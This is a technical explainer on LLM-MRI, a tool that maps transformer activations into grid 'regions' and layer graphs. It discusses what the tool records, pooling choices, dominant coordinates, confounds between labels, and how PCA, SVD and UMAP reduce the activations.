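# Brain-scan tools for language models: region maps and layer graphs of transformer activations

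## Brain scanners for language models: the idea and the background

LLM-MRI is an open-source Python package for examining the internal activity of a language model while it processes text. Four researchers at the University of Campinas and the Federal University of Technology – Paraná, both in Brazil, presented it in October 2024. The name comes from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), and the comparison is with functional MRI, which neuroscientists use to find the parts of a brain that become more active during a task. A user chooses a model and supplies documents sorted into categories. The package returns a map for each layer of the model, showing where the documents in each category fall, and a graph that joins the maps of neighbouring layers.

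Costa, Figenio and colleagues, in *LLM-MRI Python module*, demonstrate this on news articles labeled "Fake" or "True". The package feeds each article to BERT, a model Google released in 2018, and stores the activations, which are the values of the network's units as it processes the text. It then compresses each layer's activations to two dimensions and divides the result into a grid, for example ten cells by ten. Costa and colleagues call each cell a neural region. One map shows which cells the fake articles fall in, and another shows the same for the true articles. In the graph, a line joins a cell in one layer to a cell in the next if at least one article falls in both, and each further article adds to the line's weight. Lines from only fake articles are blue, lines from only true articles are orange, and shared lines are green.

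The example is an illustration and not an experiment. Costa and colleagues give neither the size of the corpus nor any measure of how far the two maps differ. What they offer is a list of three questions that a user can explore with the package:

- Do different categories of text activate different neural regions?
- How do the graphs of two categories differ in their properties?
- Are some regions more closely related to specific aspects of a category?

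On the package's own page, the first question becomes how the categories activate different regions, which assumes that they do. Costa and colleagues also hope, more ambitiously, that users will gain insight into what the network has learned about the documents' content. Whether a picture of activity can provide that insight depends on what the stored numbers are, which in turn depends on how a transformer works.

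### Inside a transformer

The transformer is the type of neural network behind BERT and most other large language models. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs a new vector of the same length for every token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. The standard size of BERT has twelve layers, and its vectors have 768 numbers each.

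Each layer has two parts. Attention mixes information between tokens, so that the vector for "bank" can come to differ according to whether "river" or "loan" stands nearby. The feed-forward layer comes afterwards and processes each token's vector separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the two steps as additions. If $x$ is the vector of one token as it enters the layer and $X$ stands for the vectors of all the tokens that attention can draw on, then

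$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(X), \qquad x^{\text{new}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x^{\text{mid}}).$$

Both parts compute something from the vector and add the result to it rather than replacing it. Researchers therefore speak of a residual stream, a running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) treats "hidden state" and "residual stream" as synonyms. The stream also carries information between distant layers. Each layer has several attention units, called heads, that run in parallel, and *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) points out that a head in the second layer can use what a head in the first layer added to the stream.

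BERT differs from this description in two ways. First, like other early transformers, it normalizes the sum itself, so its stream is not a pure running total. Normalization, which the formulas leave out, rescales the numbers to keep them in a stable range. Recent models apply it to a copy of the vector before each part of the layer. Second, BERT is an encoder, so its attention draws on the tokens to both sides. GPT-type models are decoders, whose attention reaches only the current token and earlier ones, because they have to predict the next token from what came before.

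The feed-forward layer needs one more formula:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = g(x W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}}.$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ expands the vector, in BERT from 768 numbers to 3,072. The function $g$ transforms each number separately, and $W_{\text{out}}$ brings the result back to 768. Ferrando and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for the numbers in the middle, after $g$, and call the coordinates of any other vector "units" or "dimensions". Costa and colleagues use the word more loosely. They say they study the activations of the feed-forward layers, but their example of a layer has 768 neurons, which is the width of the hidden state. To separate the two meanings, we can call the 768 coordinates that a layer passes on "hidden-state neurons" and the 3,072 numbers inside it "feed-forward neurons".

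Earlier visualization tools mostly displayed attention, but Costa and colleagues prefer the feed-forward layers. They posit that feed-forward activations carry more semantic meaning, citing two earlier studies, and that these activations suit their maps and graphs better. They add that the feed-forward layer's input already includes the output of the attention heads, which follows from the formulas above. Their paper does not test the assumption that activations carry more semantic meaning.

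The matrices $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$, together with their counterparts in attention, contain the model's weights, about 110 million numbers in the standard BERT. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every text, while the model computes new activations for each text. A news article of 300 tokens produces 300 × 768 = 230,400 hidden-state numbers in each layer, or about 2.8 million over twelve layers. Whatever BERT has learned must be in the weights, because nothing else carries over from one text to the next. LLM-MRI records activations, so its maps show the effect of the weights on a particular collection of documents, and a different collection would give different maps of the same model.

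### What a functional MRI scan measures

A functional MRI scanner divides the brain into voxels, small cubes typically two or three millimetres on each side. Each voxel contains hundreds of thousands of nerve cells. The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen that result from the cells' activity, rather than their electrical signals. When the cells in an area work harder, the vessels deliver more oxygen than the cells use, so the proportion of oxygen-rich blood rises. The scanner can detect this change because haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, has different magnetic properties with and without it. The resulting blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal peaks about five seconds after the activity that caused it. A scan produces one number per voxel every second or two.

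These numbers mean little by themselves, since every part of a living brain is active all the time. Researchers therefore work with contrasts. They scan a person under two conditions, such as reading sentences and reading lists of invented words, and test at each voxel whether the signal differs. The coloured patches in published brain images usually mark the voxels where the difference passed a statistical threshold. A patch means that the area responded more to one condition than to the other, not that the rest of the brain was idle. What the difference shows depends on how well the researchers matched the two conditions. In the BERT example, the labels "Fake" and "True" take the place of the two conditions, though news articles with different labels may also differ in topic, length and source.

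Neuroscientists also measure functional connectivity, the correlation between the activity of two voxels or brain areas over time. Two areas can be strongly correlated because one influences the other or because a third area influences both. A model that processes separate documents has no comparable time series, so tools based on this idea compute correlations across inputs.

A transformer also lacks the brain's spatial layout. Each voxel in a brain scan corresponds to a place in the skull, and neighbouring voxels show neighbouring tissue. In BERT, hidden-state neuron 12 is no closer to neuron 13 than to neuron 700. *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps* (Krug, Ratul and colleagues, 2022) adapts the head-shaped maps used in electroencephalography (EEG) to neural networks, which first required inventing a layout. The paper tries eleven methods of placing neurons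 with similar activity close together on a plane. A region in LLM-MRI is a cell in a layout that the software computes from the data, and it does not correspond to a place in the network's hardware or wiring.

A separate line of research uses language models to study the human brain with real scanners. Microsoft's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments* describes language models as the most accurate tools for predicting how a human brain responds to language. Researchers give a model the same story that a person hears in the scanner and use the model to predict the person's brain activity. In the work Microsoft reports, a language model also writes new stories meant to activate a chosen brain area, and researchers scan volunteers to test the proposed explanation of that area. LLM-MRI and similar tools involve no human subjects, and findings in one field do not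 carry over to the other.

Several unrelated programs have similar names. *Neural MRI Scanner* matches five kinds of medical scan to techniques for analysing models, and *Know-MRI* collects existing interpretation methods in one framework. A second project called *LLM-MRI* interactively displays how GPT-2 processes a prompt.

### Observing and intervening

LLM-MRI observes a model without changing its computation, as does probing, an older and more common technique. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to test whether they contain some piece of readable information. To probe BERT for the difference between fake and true news, one would record its activations for a few thousand labelled articles, train a simple classifier on most of them, and measure how often it labels the rest correctly. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and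 colleagues (2026) date the heyday of probing to 2016–2019, when researchers built a large catalogue of what layers contain, from syntactic categories to sentence length. They also caution about what one may conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

The caution applies to maps as much as to probes. If every true article in a corpus opened with the name of a news agency, a probe could score highly and a region map could show two separate clusters without BERT representing truth at all. Even if the activations did distinguish true from false, the later layers might not use the distinction.

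To find out whether a model uses something, researchers have to interfere with the model. Ablation means switching off or replacing chosen activations to see what the model can no longer do. It is also called a lesion, after the brain injuries from which neurologists learned much of what they know about the functions of different brain areas. In a simple case, researchers set a group of feed-forward neurons to zero, run the model again on the same texts, and compare the results with those of the intact model and with the effect of removing an equally large random group. If the model loses one ability and keeps the others, the chosen neurons contributed to that ability. Researchers can also interfere with the input. Ferrando and colleagues describe methods that delete one token and measure how much the probability of the model's prediction changes. Ablation results can be hard to interpret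 because zero may be a value that a neuron never takes in normal use, but they give evidence about cause. Correlations and maps can suggest which neurons to ablate.

### From image networks to LLM-MRI

Researchers were compressing hidden states to look at them decades before the transformer. Barez and colleagues trace the practice to Jeffrey Elman. In 1991, he used principal component analysis, a standard way of reducing many dimensions to a few, to follow the hidden state of a small recurrent network from word to word through a sentence.

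The closest forerunner of the region map comes from computer vision. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Shan Carter of Google and colleagues at OpenAI ran a million photographs through the image classifier InceptionV1 and took one activation vector at random from each. They arranged the vectors on a plane with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep similar points close together, and divided the plane into a grid. They then averaged the vectors in each cell and generated an image to show what the average represents. In one layer, animal heads appeared in one corner and lettering on the opposite side. LLM-MRI later also combined UMAP with a grid, but it doesn't generate images, so its region maps show only which documents fall in a cell, not what the cell represents. Carter and colleagues also warned that an atlas includes only the activations that the sampled data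 produce.

The graph comes from a different line of research. In *Towards explaining deep neural networks through graph analysis*, Horta and Mileo (2019) proposed a graph of the statistical correlations between a network's neurons. Horta, Tiddi and colleagues (2021) formally defined it in *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis* and tested it on three image datasets. They credited the idea to the functional graphs used in neuroscience. Each node of their co-activation graph is one neuron, and each edge is the correlation between two neurons' activations over a set of images. Their key hypothesis was that the knowledge in such a graph reflects what the network learned in training, which is a strong claim because the graph records only correlations. In *Adapting Graph-Based Analysis for Knowledge Extraction from Transformer Models*, Weil, Horta and colleagues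 (2025) extended the method to transformer encoders, including BERT.

Costa and colleagues presented LLM-MRI at the Brazilian Symposium on Databases in October 2024. A year later, the same four researchers presented a paper in Portuguese at a Brazilian workshop on e-science, *Explicabilidade de LLMs usando Grafos de Ativação de Regiões Neurais (NRAGs)* (Gomes-Jr, Santanchè and colleagues). It named the graphs Neural Region Activation Graphs, or NRAGs. Their nodes are regions, and their edges join regions of neighbouring layers. The researchers regard the work of Horta and colleagues as the most similar to their own, but list three differences: they study language models instead of image networks, their nodes are regions instead of single neurons, and the document labels yield several sets of edges over the same nodes. They also report, without explaining why, that decoder models gave significantly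 worse results than encoders in a first exploration. This is an important limitation because the best-known chat models are decoders.

In version 0.1.0 of *LLM-MRI*, the user chose the size of the grid and got maps and graphs. Version 0.2.1 offers three methods of reduction and lets the user keep more than two dimensions. With more than two, there is no grid, and the package joins neighbouring layers by the correlation of their reduced activations, which makes its graphs more like those of Horta and colleagues. The new version also calculates seven measures of a graph's structure and includes a probe, which trains one classifier on the full activations and another on the reduced ones. The difference between their scores helps the user estimate how much information about the labels was lost in the reduction. The documentation lists no function for ablation.

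## Recording a model's activations on a set of documents

The first stage of a scan needs an open-weight model, one that the user can download and run. A company that offers its model only through a web service returns the text but not the activations. *LLM-MRI* takes the name of a model on Hugging Face, the site where developers publish most open-weight models, and a dataset with one column of texts and one of labels. Its documentation uses a multilingual version of DistilBERT, a smaller BERT with six layers instead of twelve. *Avaliação do uso de Explicabilidade de LLMs e Grafos de Ativação (NRAGs)*, by Pereira, Pacheco and colleagues, applies the package to scientific abstracts. It uses the English DistilBERT because that model is lighter than BERT and keeps about 97% of its performance.

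The tokenizer splits each document into tokens and, for models of the BERT family, adds a special marker token at the start and another at the end. DistilBERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so the software cuts off the rest of longer documents. To process several documents together, the software pads the shorter ones with empty tokens and excludes these from the attention calculation. The model then runs once from its first layer to its last, which is called a forward pass, and the software copies the activations at chosen points as they are computed. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, is disabled so that the same document gives the same numbers every time. The model generates no text during the scan, so a scan of a chat model shows its activations as it reads an article but not as it writes an answer.

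### Where to take the recording

A transformer layer offers several places to copy numbers from, and they contain different things. The sizes below are those of BERT and DistilBERT.

| Recording point | Numbers per token | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 768 | What attention adds to the token's vector in this layer |
| Inside of the feed-forward layer | 3,072 | The feed-forward neurons, after the function $g$ |
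| Feed-forward output | 768 | What the feed-forward layer adds to the token's vector |
| Block output | 768 | The hidden state, which includes the additions of all layers so far |

The block output is the easiest to get because Hugging Face's software returns the hidden states of all layers if the user sets one option. The other points usually require a hook, a short function that the user attaches to one part of the network to copy the values that pass through it.

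Convenience has a price here, because the hidden state is a sum. If $x^{(0)}$ is the vector with which a token enters the first layer, and $a^{(\ell)}$ and $f^{(\ell)}$ are the outputs of attention and of the feed-forward layer in layer $\ell$, then, leaving normalization aside,

$$x^{(L)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(a^{(\ell)} + f^{(\ell)}\right).$$

Suppose attention in layer 2 detects the name of a news agency and adds to the vector a component that distinguishes true articles from fake ones. The difference can then appear in the hidden states of layers 2 to 6, although layers 3 to 6 did nothing to produce it. Recording only $f^{(\ell)}$ would show what each feed-forward layer contributed but miss whatever attention contributed directly.

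Studies comparing language models with human brains have the same difficulty. In *Attention-Side Transformer Computations Organize Shared Multilingual Brain Alignment during Naturalistic Story Listening*, Uyar objects that most of them rely on the returned hidden states, which leaves unclear which computation inside the model carries the signal. Uyar instead recorded intermediate states of two multilingual models and compared them with brain scans of 94 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, French or Chinese. As the title indicates, the attention side mattered for what the languages share. This result concerns brain data, but it shows that the choice of recording point can change the conclusion.

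### What LLM-MRI saves

The package almost certainly saves hidden states, Hugging Face's name for block outputs, although Costa and colleagues describe a study of feed-forward layers. A sample map in the package's documentation is labeled "hidden_state_1_true", and the caption of the map in the 2024 paper refers to the "second hidden state layer". The paper's example layer has 768 neurons, which also matches the size of the hidden state. Pereira and colleagues also say that the package captures the activations of the hidden layers.

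Costa, Santanchè and Gomes Jr. (2025) report in *Framework para visualização e análise dos padrões de ativação das redes neurais* that work on the software began as a replication of the second chapter of *Natural Language Processing with Transformers*, a textbook by Tunstall, von Werra and Wolf. That chapter uses hidden states from DistilBERT as features for classifying text.

One reason for studying feed-forward layers is that they already take in the output of attention, which is equally true of the hidden state. Another is the claim that feed-forward activations carry more meaning, which is harder to apply to the hidden state. One of the two studies cited for that claim, Geva et al. (2022), examines how feed-forward layers promote concepts in the model's vocabulary, so it concerns the separate additions $f^{(\ell)}$. The hidden state mixes those additions with the attention outputs and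 the original word vector. To study feed-forward layers in particular, a user would have to attach hooks to them.

### From one vector per token to one per document

A region map has one point per document, but the model produces one vector per token. Pooling closes the gap. For a document of $n$ tokens with hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_n$ in some layer, the usual choices are the first token ($v = h_1$), the last token ($v = h_n$) and the average,

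$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_t.$$

In BERT and DistilBERT, the first token is a marker that the tokenizer adds. It has no meaning of its own, but attention can fill its vector with information from anywhere in the document. Google trained BERT's marker partly on a whole-passage task, judging whether one passage follows another. DistilBERT's training omits that task, so it does not specifically train the marker's vector to summarize the document. First-token pooling also makes the first map, taken before layer 1, useless, because attention has not yet run and the marker has the same vector in every document.

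Averaging weights every token equally. It gives a sensible vector even before layer 1, where it summarizes which words occur, with their positions mixed in. But in a 300-token article, a single token contributes only 1/300 of the average, and any further effect must come through its influence on the other tokens' vectors. Averaging can therefore obscure a difference between two categories that depends on a few words, such as a "not" or a misquoted figure. A freeCodeCamp tutorial on visualizing hidden states averages over tokens, which is a reasonable default for short texts.

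The last token suits decoders because it is the only one that can attend to the whole text. But the model also uses that token's vector to predict the next token. Most articles end in a full stop, and what comes next may have little to do with the article's subject. If the articles from one website all end with an invitation to subscribe, the last-token map will separate that website from the others very cleanly because of that ending.

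In *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, Pochinkov et al. (2024) give an example of how specific a single token's vector can be. They patched the activations at the double line break between two paragraphs, copying them from one run of a model into another. This transferred significant information about the next paragraph. A user who pooled on that token would get a map of upcoming paragraphs as much as of the text already read.

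In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro train small probes for purposes such as safety checks, using the hidden states of a model that is already answering users. The probes learn which information to use from all tokens and layers, rather than from one fixed in advance. This works for a classifier because it can learn from the labels which vectors are useful. It would be a dubious improvement for an exploratory map, because a pooling rule chosen to separate the labels will tend to produce maps in which they are separate.

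The LLM-MRI papers and documentation don't state which pooling method the package uses. The package grew out of a textbook chapter that uses the first token, so that is the most likely choice, at least for the early versions.

### Why decoders may have done worse

If the package does use the first token, that might explain the poor results that Gomes-Jr and colleagues got from decoders. This explanation is conjecture, because they mention the results in only one sentence near the end of their paper, don't name the models or the measure, and describe the comparison as work in progress.

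A decoder's attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the first token's hidden state in every layer depends only on that token, not on the article's other 299. Many decoders, including the Llama family, place an opening marker before every text. All 1,500 documents in a corpus would then have the same first-token vector, and any layout of them on a plane would be arbitrary. GPT-2's tokenizer adds no such marker, so all articles that begin with the same word, such as "The", would fall on a single point. In both cases, the layout would seem to show that the documents' labels make no difference to the model.

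An easy way to test the conjecture is to scan the same corpus with the same decoder three times, using first-token, last-token and average pooling in turn. If pooling is the cause, the first scan should fail and the other two should recover much of what the encoder scans showed.

Another possible cause is that a left-to-right model computes each word's vector without the context to its right. *Fine-Tuning and Masked Language Models*, a textbook chapter, describes this as an obvious shortcoming for classifying or labeling text. Averaging over a decoder's tokens therefore mixes vectors computed from most of the document with vectors computed from almost none of it, which would weaken a map but not empty it. Decoders seem less likely to lack the information entirely, since Meyoyan and Del Corro's probes rely on reading labels from the hidden states of a model that generates text. A few very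 large activations could also be responsible, as they tend to be most extreme in decoders and at the first token.

### Coordinates that dominate the recording

The 768 coordinates of a hidden state do not vary on the same scale. This matters because every later step, beginning with the reduction to two dimensions, depends on how far apart the documents' vectors are. If coordinate $j$ has standard deviation $\sigma_j$ over the corpus, the average squared distance between two documents drawn independently is

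$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v - v' \rVert^2 = 2\sum_{j}\sigma_j^2.$$

If 767 coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.3 and one has a standard deviation of 15, the 767 together contribute 69 to the sum of squares and the one contributes 225, about 77% of the total. The map would then mostly show a single hidden-state neuron.

A large coordinate that hardly varies between documents mostly cancels out of the distance between two vectors, but it can inflate their cosine similarity, the other common measure, which compares their directions. Suppose two documents both have the value 50 in one coordinate, and the rest of their vectors are orthogonal and each have length 8. Their cosine similarity is $2500/(2500+64)$, or about 0.98, so the documents look almost identical.

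William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel showed in *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) that this happens in practice. In the models they studied, which included BERT and GPT-2, a small number of "rogue dimensions", often only one to three, dominated the standard measures of similarity. These were not the coordinates that mattered most to the models' behaviour. Their simplest remedy was to standardize each coordinate by subtracting its mean over the corpus and dividing by its standard deviation:

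$$z_j = \frac{v_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

In the example above, standardizing reduces the dominant neuron's share of the squared distance from 77% to about 0.13% (1 in 768). It also enlarges coordinates that barely vary, which may be mostly noise. Standardizing is still worth trying, because if the map changes completely, the original probably reflected only a few neurons.

Larger decoders have a more extreme version of the problem. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found a handful of activations that can be 100,000 times larger than others in the same model. They occur in a few fixed coordinates and at particular tokens, very often the first, and their values barely change with the text. Performance collapsed when the researchers set a few of them to zero, but changed little when they replaced them with their average value.

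In the 2025 paper *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen and colleagues examined a wider range of models and found that some massive activations can be suppressed without such a collapse. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, also from 2025, Qiu and colleagues added a gate to the output of attention, which greatly reduced the massive activations in the models they trained. How much massive activations distort a scan therefore depends on the model, so it is worth plotting the largest coordinates before drawing any map.

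Massive activations can also make pooled activations depend on document length. Suppose the first token of every document has the value 2,000 in one coordinate, and the other tokens have values near zero there. Averaging over $n$ tokens gives about $2000/n$, which is 20 for a document of 100 tokens and 5 for one of 400. These averages are still far larger than the values in an ordinary coordinate. Standardizing reduces the coordinate's weight but keeps the length information. Omitting the first token from the average removes most of that information.

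The textbook recipe behind LLM-MRI includes rescaling. In online study notes on the same method, Alex explains that UMAP works best when every coordinate runs from 0 to 1, and applies a scaler first. This prevents a neuron from dominating just because its values are on a larger scale, although a single document with an extreme value can squeeze all the others into a narrow part of the range. This step does not appear in LLM-MRI's documentation.

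### How much there is to store

Pooling also decides whether a scan fits on an ordinary computer. The corpus of Pereira and colleagues has 500 abstracts from each of three fields, or 1,500 documents. DistilBERT gives seven hidden states for each token, one before the first layer and one after each of the six layers. At 4 bytes per number, the pooled recording takes

$$1{,}500 \times 7 \times 768 \times 4 \approx 32 \text{ million bytes},$$

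or 32 MB, about as much as a few photographs. If the software keeps every token, at 300 tokens per document, the total is 300 times larger, about 9.7 GB. The inside of the feed-forward layers would need about 33 GB for the same documents, because it has four times as many numbers in each of six layers.

Larger models need more storage. Llama-2-7B has 33 hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so activations for the same 1,500 documents would take about 0.8 GB pooled and 243 GB unpooled. Pooling each document's activations as soon as it has gone through the model avoids storing the full 243 GB, but the user must then choose the pooling method in advance and repeat the scan to try another.

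In their 2025 report, Costa and colleagues measured time and memory use for three models. Both were similar across the models when there were few documents, and the differences grew with the size of the corpus. They consider the memory result important because the package keeps all activations in RAM. They conclude that the package needs to make better use of GPUs, but the documentation of version 0.2.1 still recommends running it on the CPU.

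### What else differs between the documents

The user chooses labels to mark a particular difference between documents, but the model processes everything in the text. A region map therefore doesn't separate that difference from differences in length, layout, source or spelling.

The 2025 report identifies the corpus in the fake-news example as Fake.Br, a collection of Brazilian news in Portuguese. Its creators matched each fake article with a true one on a similar subject, which helps control for topic, but the true articles are on average several times as long. The creators also supply a version with the texts cut to comparable lengths, and Costa and colleagues do not say which version they used. If they used the full texts, many true articles would fill DistilBERT's 512 tokens while many fake ones would fall well short. Clear differences between the two maps could then mean that the model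 distinguishes long documents from short ones.

The choice of model in that set-up is also odd, because distilbert-base-uncased was trained on English text. Its tokenizer strips the accents from Portuguese words and breaks many of them into fragments, so the activations may reflect letter patterns more than the articles' claims. The multilingual model in the package's documentation is a better choice for this corpus.

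In another use of the package, Gomes-Jr and colleagues divide medical students' written answers into high and low expertise by test score. Better students may write more or use more technical terms, and the paper does not report the lengths of the answers. Scientific abstracts are safer because they share a format and are roughly the same length, but one paper can belong to both artificial intelligence and computer vision. If its abstract enters the corpus under both labels, both copies fall in the same region, and the two fields appear to overlap inside the model because the catalogue lists the paper under both.

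If the true and fake documents also differ in length, formatting or source, a statistical test can confirm that their activations differ, but not why. The corpus has to be fixed before the scan by cutting all documents to the same number of tokens, stripping headers and sign-offs, drawing the documents for each label from several sources, and removing duplicates. It also helps to compare two sets with the same label, such as true articles from two different newspapers. If their maps differ as much as the maps for true and fake articles, the labels explain very little of the difference.

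## Reducing each layer to a two-dimensional region map

After pooling, the recording of one layer is a matrix $X$ with a row for each document and a column for each hidden-state neuron. For the scientific abstracts that Pereira and colleagues collected, $X$ has 1,500 rows and 768 columns for each hidden state of DistilBERT. Each row is a point in 768-dimensional space, where documents with similar activations lie close together. LLM-MRI replaces each row with two numbers, the document's position on a flat map, and does this separately for every layer.

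The original package always used UMAP for this step. The current version of *LLM-MRI* also offers principal component analysis (PCA) and singular value decomposition (SVD). With PCA, a user can trace a position on the map back to the neurons, which is not possible with UMAP.

### Principal component analysis and singular value decomposition

PCA finds the direction in which the documents differ most. Let $v_i$ be the vector of document $i$ and $\mu$ the average over all $m$ documents. The first principal component is the direction $w_1$, of length 1, with the largest variance:

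$$w_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert w \rVert = 1} \; \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(w\cdot(v_i-\mu)\big)^2.$$

The second component, $w_2$, has the largest variance among the directions at right angles to $w_1$. The position of document $i$ on the map is then

$$y_i = \big(w_1\cdot(v_i-\mu),\; w_2\cdot(v_i-\mu)\big).$$

Each component consists of 768 numbers, called loadings, one for each neuron. Each axis of the map is therefore a weighted combination of neurons, and the loadings show which neurons most affect a document's position along that axis.

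The components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix $C = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_i (v_i-\mu)(v_i-\mu)^\top$, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance along component $k$. The map keeps a fraction $(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)/\sum_k \lambda_k$ of the total variance. If the variance were spread evenly over all 768 directions, that fraction would be 2/768, or 0.26%. Real activations are much less even, but a report should still give the fraction alongside any PCA map. PCA also doesn't use the labels, so if true and fake articles differ mainly along the fortieth component, the map will show whatever varies more, such as topic or length.

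SVD factors a matrix as $X = USV^\top$. Each of $U$ and $V$ has perpendicular columns of length 1, and $S$ has the singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$ on its diagonal. The first two columns of $V$ are the axes, and the first two columns of $US$ are the documents' coordinates. If the user first subtracts $\mu$ from every row, the result is the same as PCA, with $\lambda_k = s_k^2/(m-1)$.

If the mean isn't subtracted first, SVD's first axis may not separate the documents. For example, three documents might have the vectors (50, 1), (50, 0) and (50, −1) across two neurons. PCA's first axis is neuron 2, the only one that varies. The first axis of SVD on the raw numbers is neuron 1, which has the largest values, so all three documents get the coordinate 50. Hidden states often contain large, nearly constant coordinates, so a raw SVD map may have only one useful dimension. LLM-MRI lists SVD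 and PCA as separate options, which suggests that its SVD skips the subtraction, but the documentation doesn't confirm this.

### UMAP

UMAP positions documents by their nearest neighbours instead of by variance. *UMAP* (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) derives the method from topology and Riemannian geometry, but also describes it as two operations on a graph. The algorithm links each document to its nearest neighbours, then looks for a two-dimensional layout that keeps linked documents together.

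It starts by finding the $k$ nearest neighbours of each document in the full 768 dimensions. The standard software uses $k = 15$ unless the user changes it. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance from document $i$ to its neighbour $j$, and $\rho_i$ is the distance to the nearest neighbour of all (ignoring exact duplicates), the link from $i$ to $j$ has the weight

$$w_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(0,\, d_{ij}-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right).$$

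The nearest neighbour gets a weight of 1, and the others get less. The algorithm chooses $\sigma_i$ for each document so that its weights add up to $\log_2 k$. With $k = 4$, for example, they must add up to 2. A document whose four neighbours lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 has the weights 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. A document whose neighbours lie at 10, 20, 30 and 40 has the same weights, because its $\sigma_i$ is ten times as large.

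Two documents may disagree about how close they are, since each has its own scale. UMAP merges the two weights into one:

$$\mu_{ij} = w_{ij} + w_{ji} - w_{ij}w_{ji}.$$

Weights of 0.54 and 0.30 combine to give 0.68. If the weights were the probabilities of two independent links, 0.68 would be the probability that at least one of them exists. The weights are "fuzzy" because a link can exist to a degree between 0 and 1.

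The layout comes next. Each document gets a starting position $y_i$ on the plane, and a similar formula turns distances on the plane into weights:

$$\nu_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+a\,\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^{2b}}.$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ depend on a setting called min-dist, which controls how tightly points can pack together. UMAP then moves the points to reduce the cross-entropy between the two sets of weights:

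$$\sum_{i<j}\left[\mu_{ij}\log\frac{\mu_{ij}}{\nu_{ij}} + (1-\mu_{ij})\log\frac{1-\mu_{ij}}{1-\nu_{ij}}\right].$$

The first term is large when linked documents are far apart on the plane, so it pulls them together. The second is large when unlinked documents are close, so it pushes them apart. *Probabilistic Foundations of Fuzzy Simplicial Sets for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) derives this formula from a probabilistic model as the special case where all links are independent. Going through every pair would take too long for a large corpus, so the software draws linked pairs at random, pulls them together, and pushes each away from a few other randomly chosen points.

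### Laying the grid and counting documents

Each document now has two coordinates, and the package divides the plane into cells. The documentation gives the number of cells but not the rule for placing their edges. A natural rule stretches the grid from the smallest coordinate to the largest on each axis. On a grid with $g$ cells per side, a document with horizontal coordinate $y$ then falls in column

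$$\left\lfloor g\,\frac{y-y_{\min}}{y_{\max}-y_{\min}}\right\rfloor + 1,$$

and the document with the largest coordinate goes in the last column. The rows work the same way.

Suppose there are six news articles and a two-by-two grid. Cell *a* is at the top left, *b* at the top right, *c* at the bottom left and *d* at the bottom right. Both coordinates run from 0 to 4, so the dividing lines are at 2.

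| Document | Label | Position | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | (0.0, 4.0) | *a* |
| 2 | True | (1.9, 3.5) | *a* |
| 3 | True | (2.1, 3.4) | *b* |
| 4 | Fake | (4.0, 2.2) | *b* |
| 5 | Fake | (0.6, 0.0) | *c* |
| 6 | Fake | (1.5, 1.2) | *c* |

The region map colours cells *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* by their document counts, which are 2, 2, 2 and 0. The counts are 2, 1, 0 and 0 in the map for true articles, and 0, 1, 2 and 0 in the map for fake articles. Both maps use the same layout, because the package reduces the whole corpus first and then counts one label at a time. Readers can reasonably compare the two maps of one layer, but not the same cell in different layers, because each layer has its own layout.

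The grid can also separate documents that are close together but on opposite sides of a cell boundary. Documents 2 and 3 are almost at the same point but fall in different cells, while documents 1 and 2 share a cell despite being nearly nine times as far apart. Larger cells make such splits less frequent but group more documents that have little in common.

As cells get smaller, there are soon too few documents to fill them. Pereira and colleagues sample 70 abstracts at a time, a number they chose to get stable graphs. If 70 documents landed at random on a ten-by-ten grid, they would occupy about 50 cells, and about 35 of those would contain a single document. Real documents cluster, so they would occupy fewer cells, but many regions would still only mark the position of one abstract.

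### What a region is

The LLM-MRI papers describe regions in two inconsistent ways. Costa and colleagues (2024) write that the package maps individual neurons into regions "that aggregate neurons with similar activation patterns", and Pereira and colleagues also describe each cell as a group of neurons with similar patterns. On this reading, a region would resemble a brain area, a group of units that tend to work together.

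The procedure in the same papers, however, gives two coordinates to each document, not to each neuron, so a cell contains documents. The documentation of an earlier version of *LLM-MRI* describes a scatter plot of the documents' positions in a layer, and describes the region map as the same plot divided into a grid. The graph in the 2025 report by Costa and colleagues also suggests that cells contain documents, because it connects regions that the same documents activated.

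Grouping neurons would require transposing the matrix. Each of the 768 rows of $X^\top$ lists one neuron's values over the 1,500 documents. Reducing $X^\top$ would put neurons with similar values close together, so each cell would be a set of neurons. A document would activate all the cells to different degrees instead of falling in one, so the package could not count documents per cell as it does now.

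A region in LLM-MRI is therefore a set of documents whose activations in one layer are similar enough to fall in the same square. It also corresponds loosely to a part of the space of possible activations. Gomes-Jr and colleagues come closest to this second sense when they describe regions of a layer's multidimensional space and contrast them with specific neurons.

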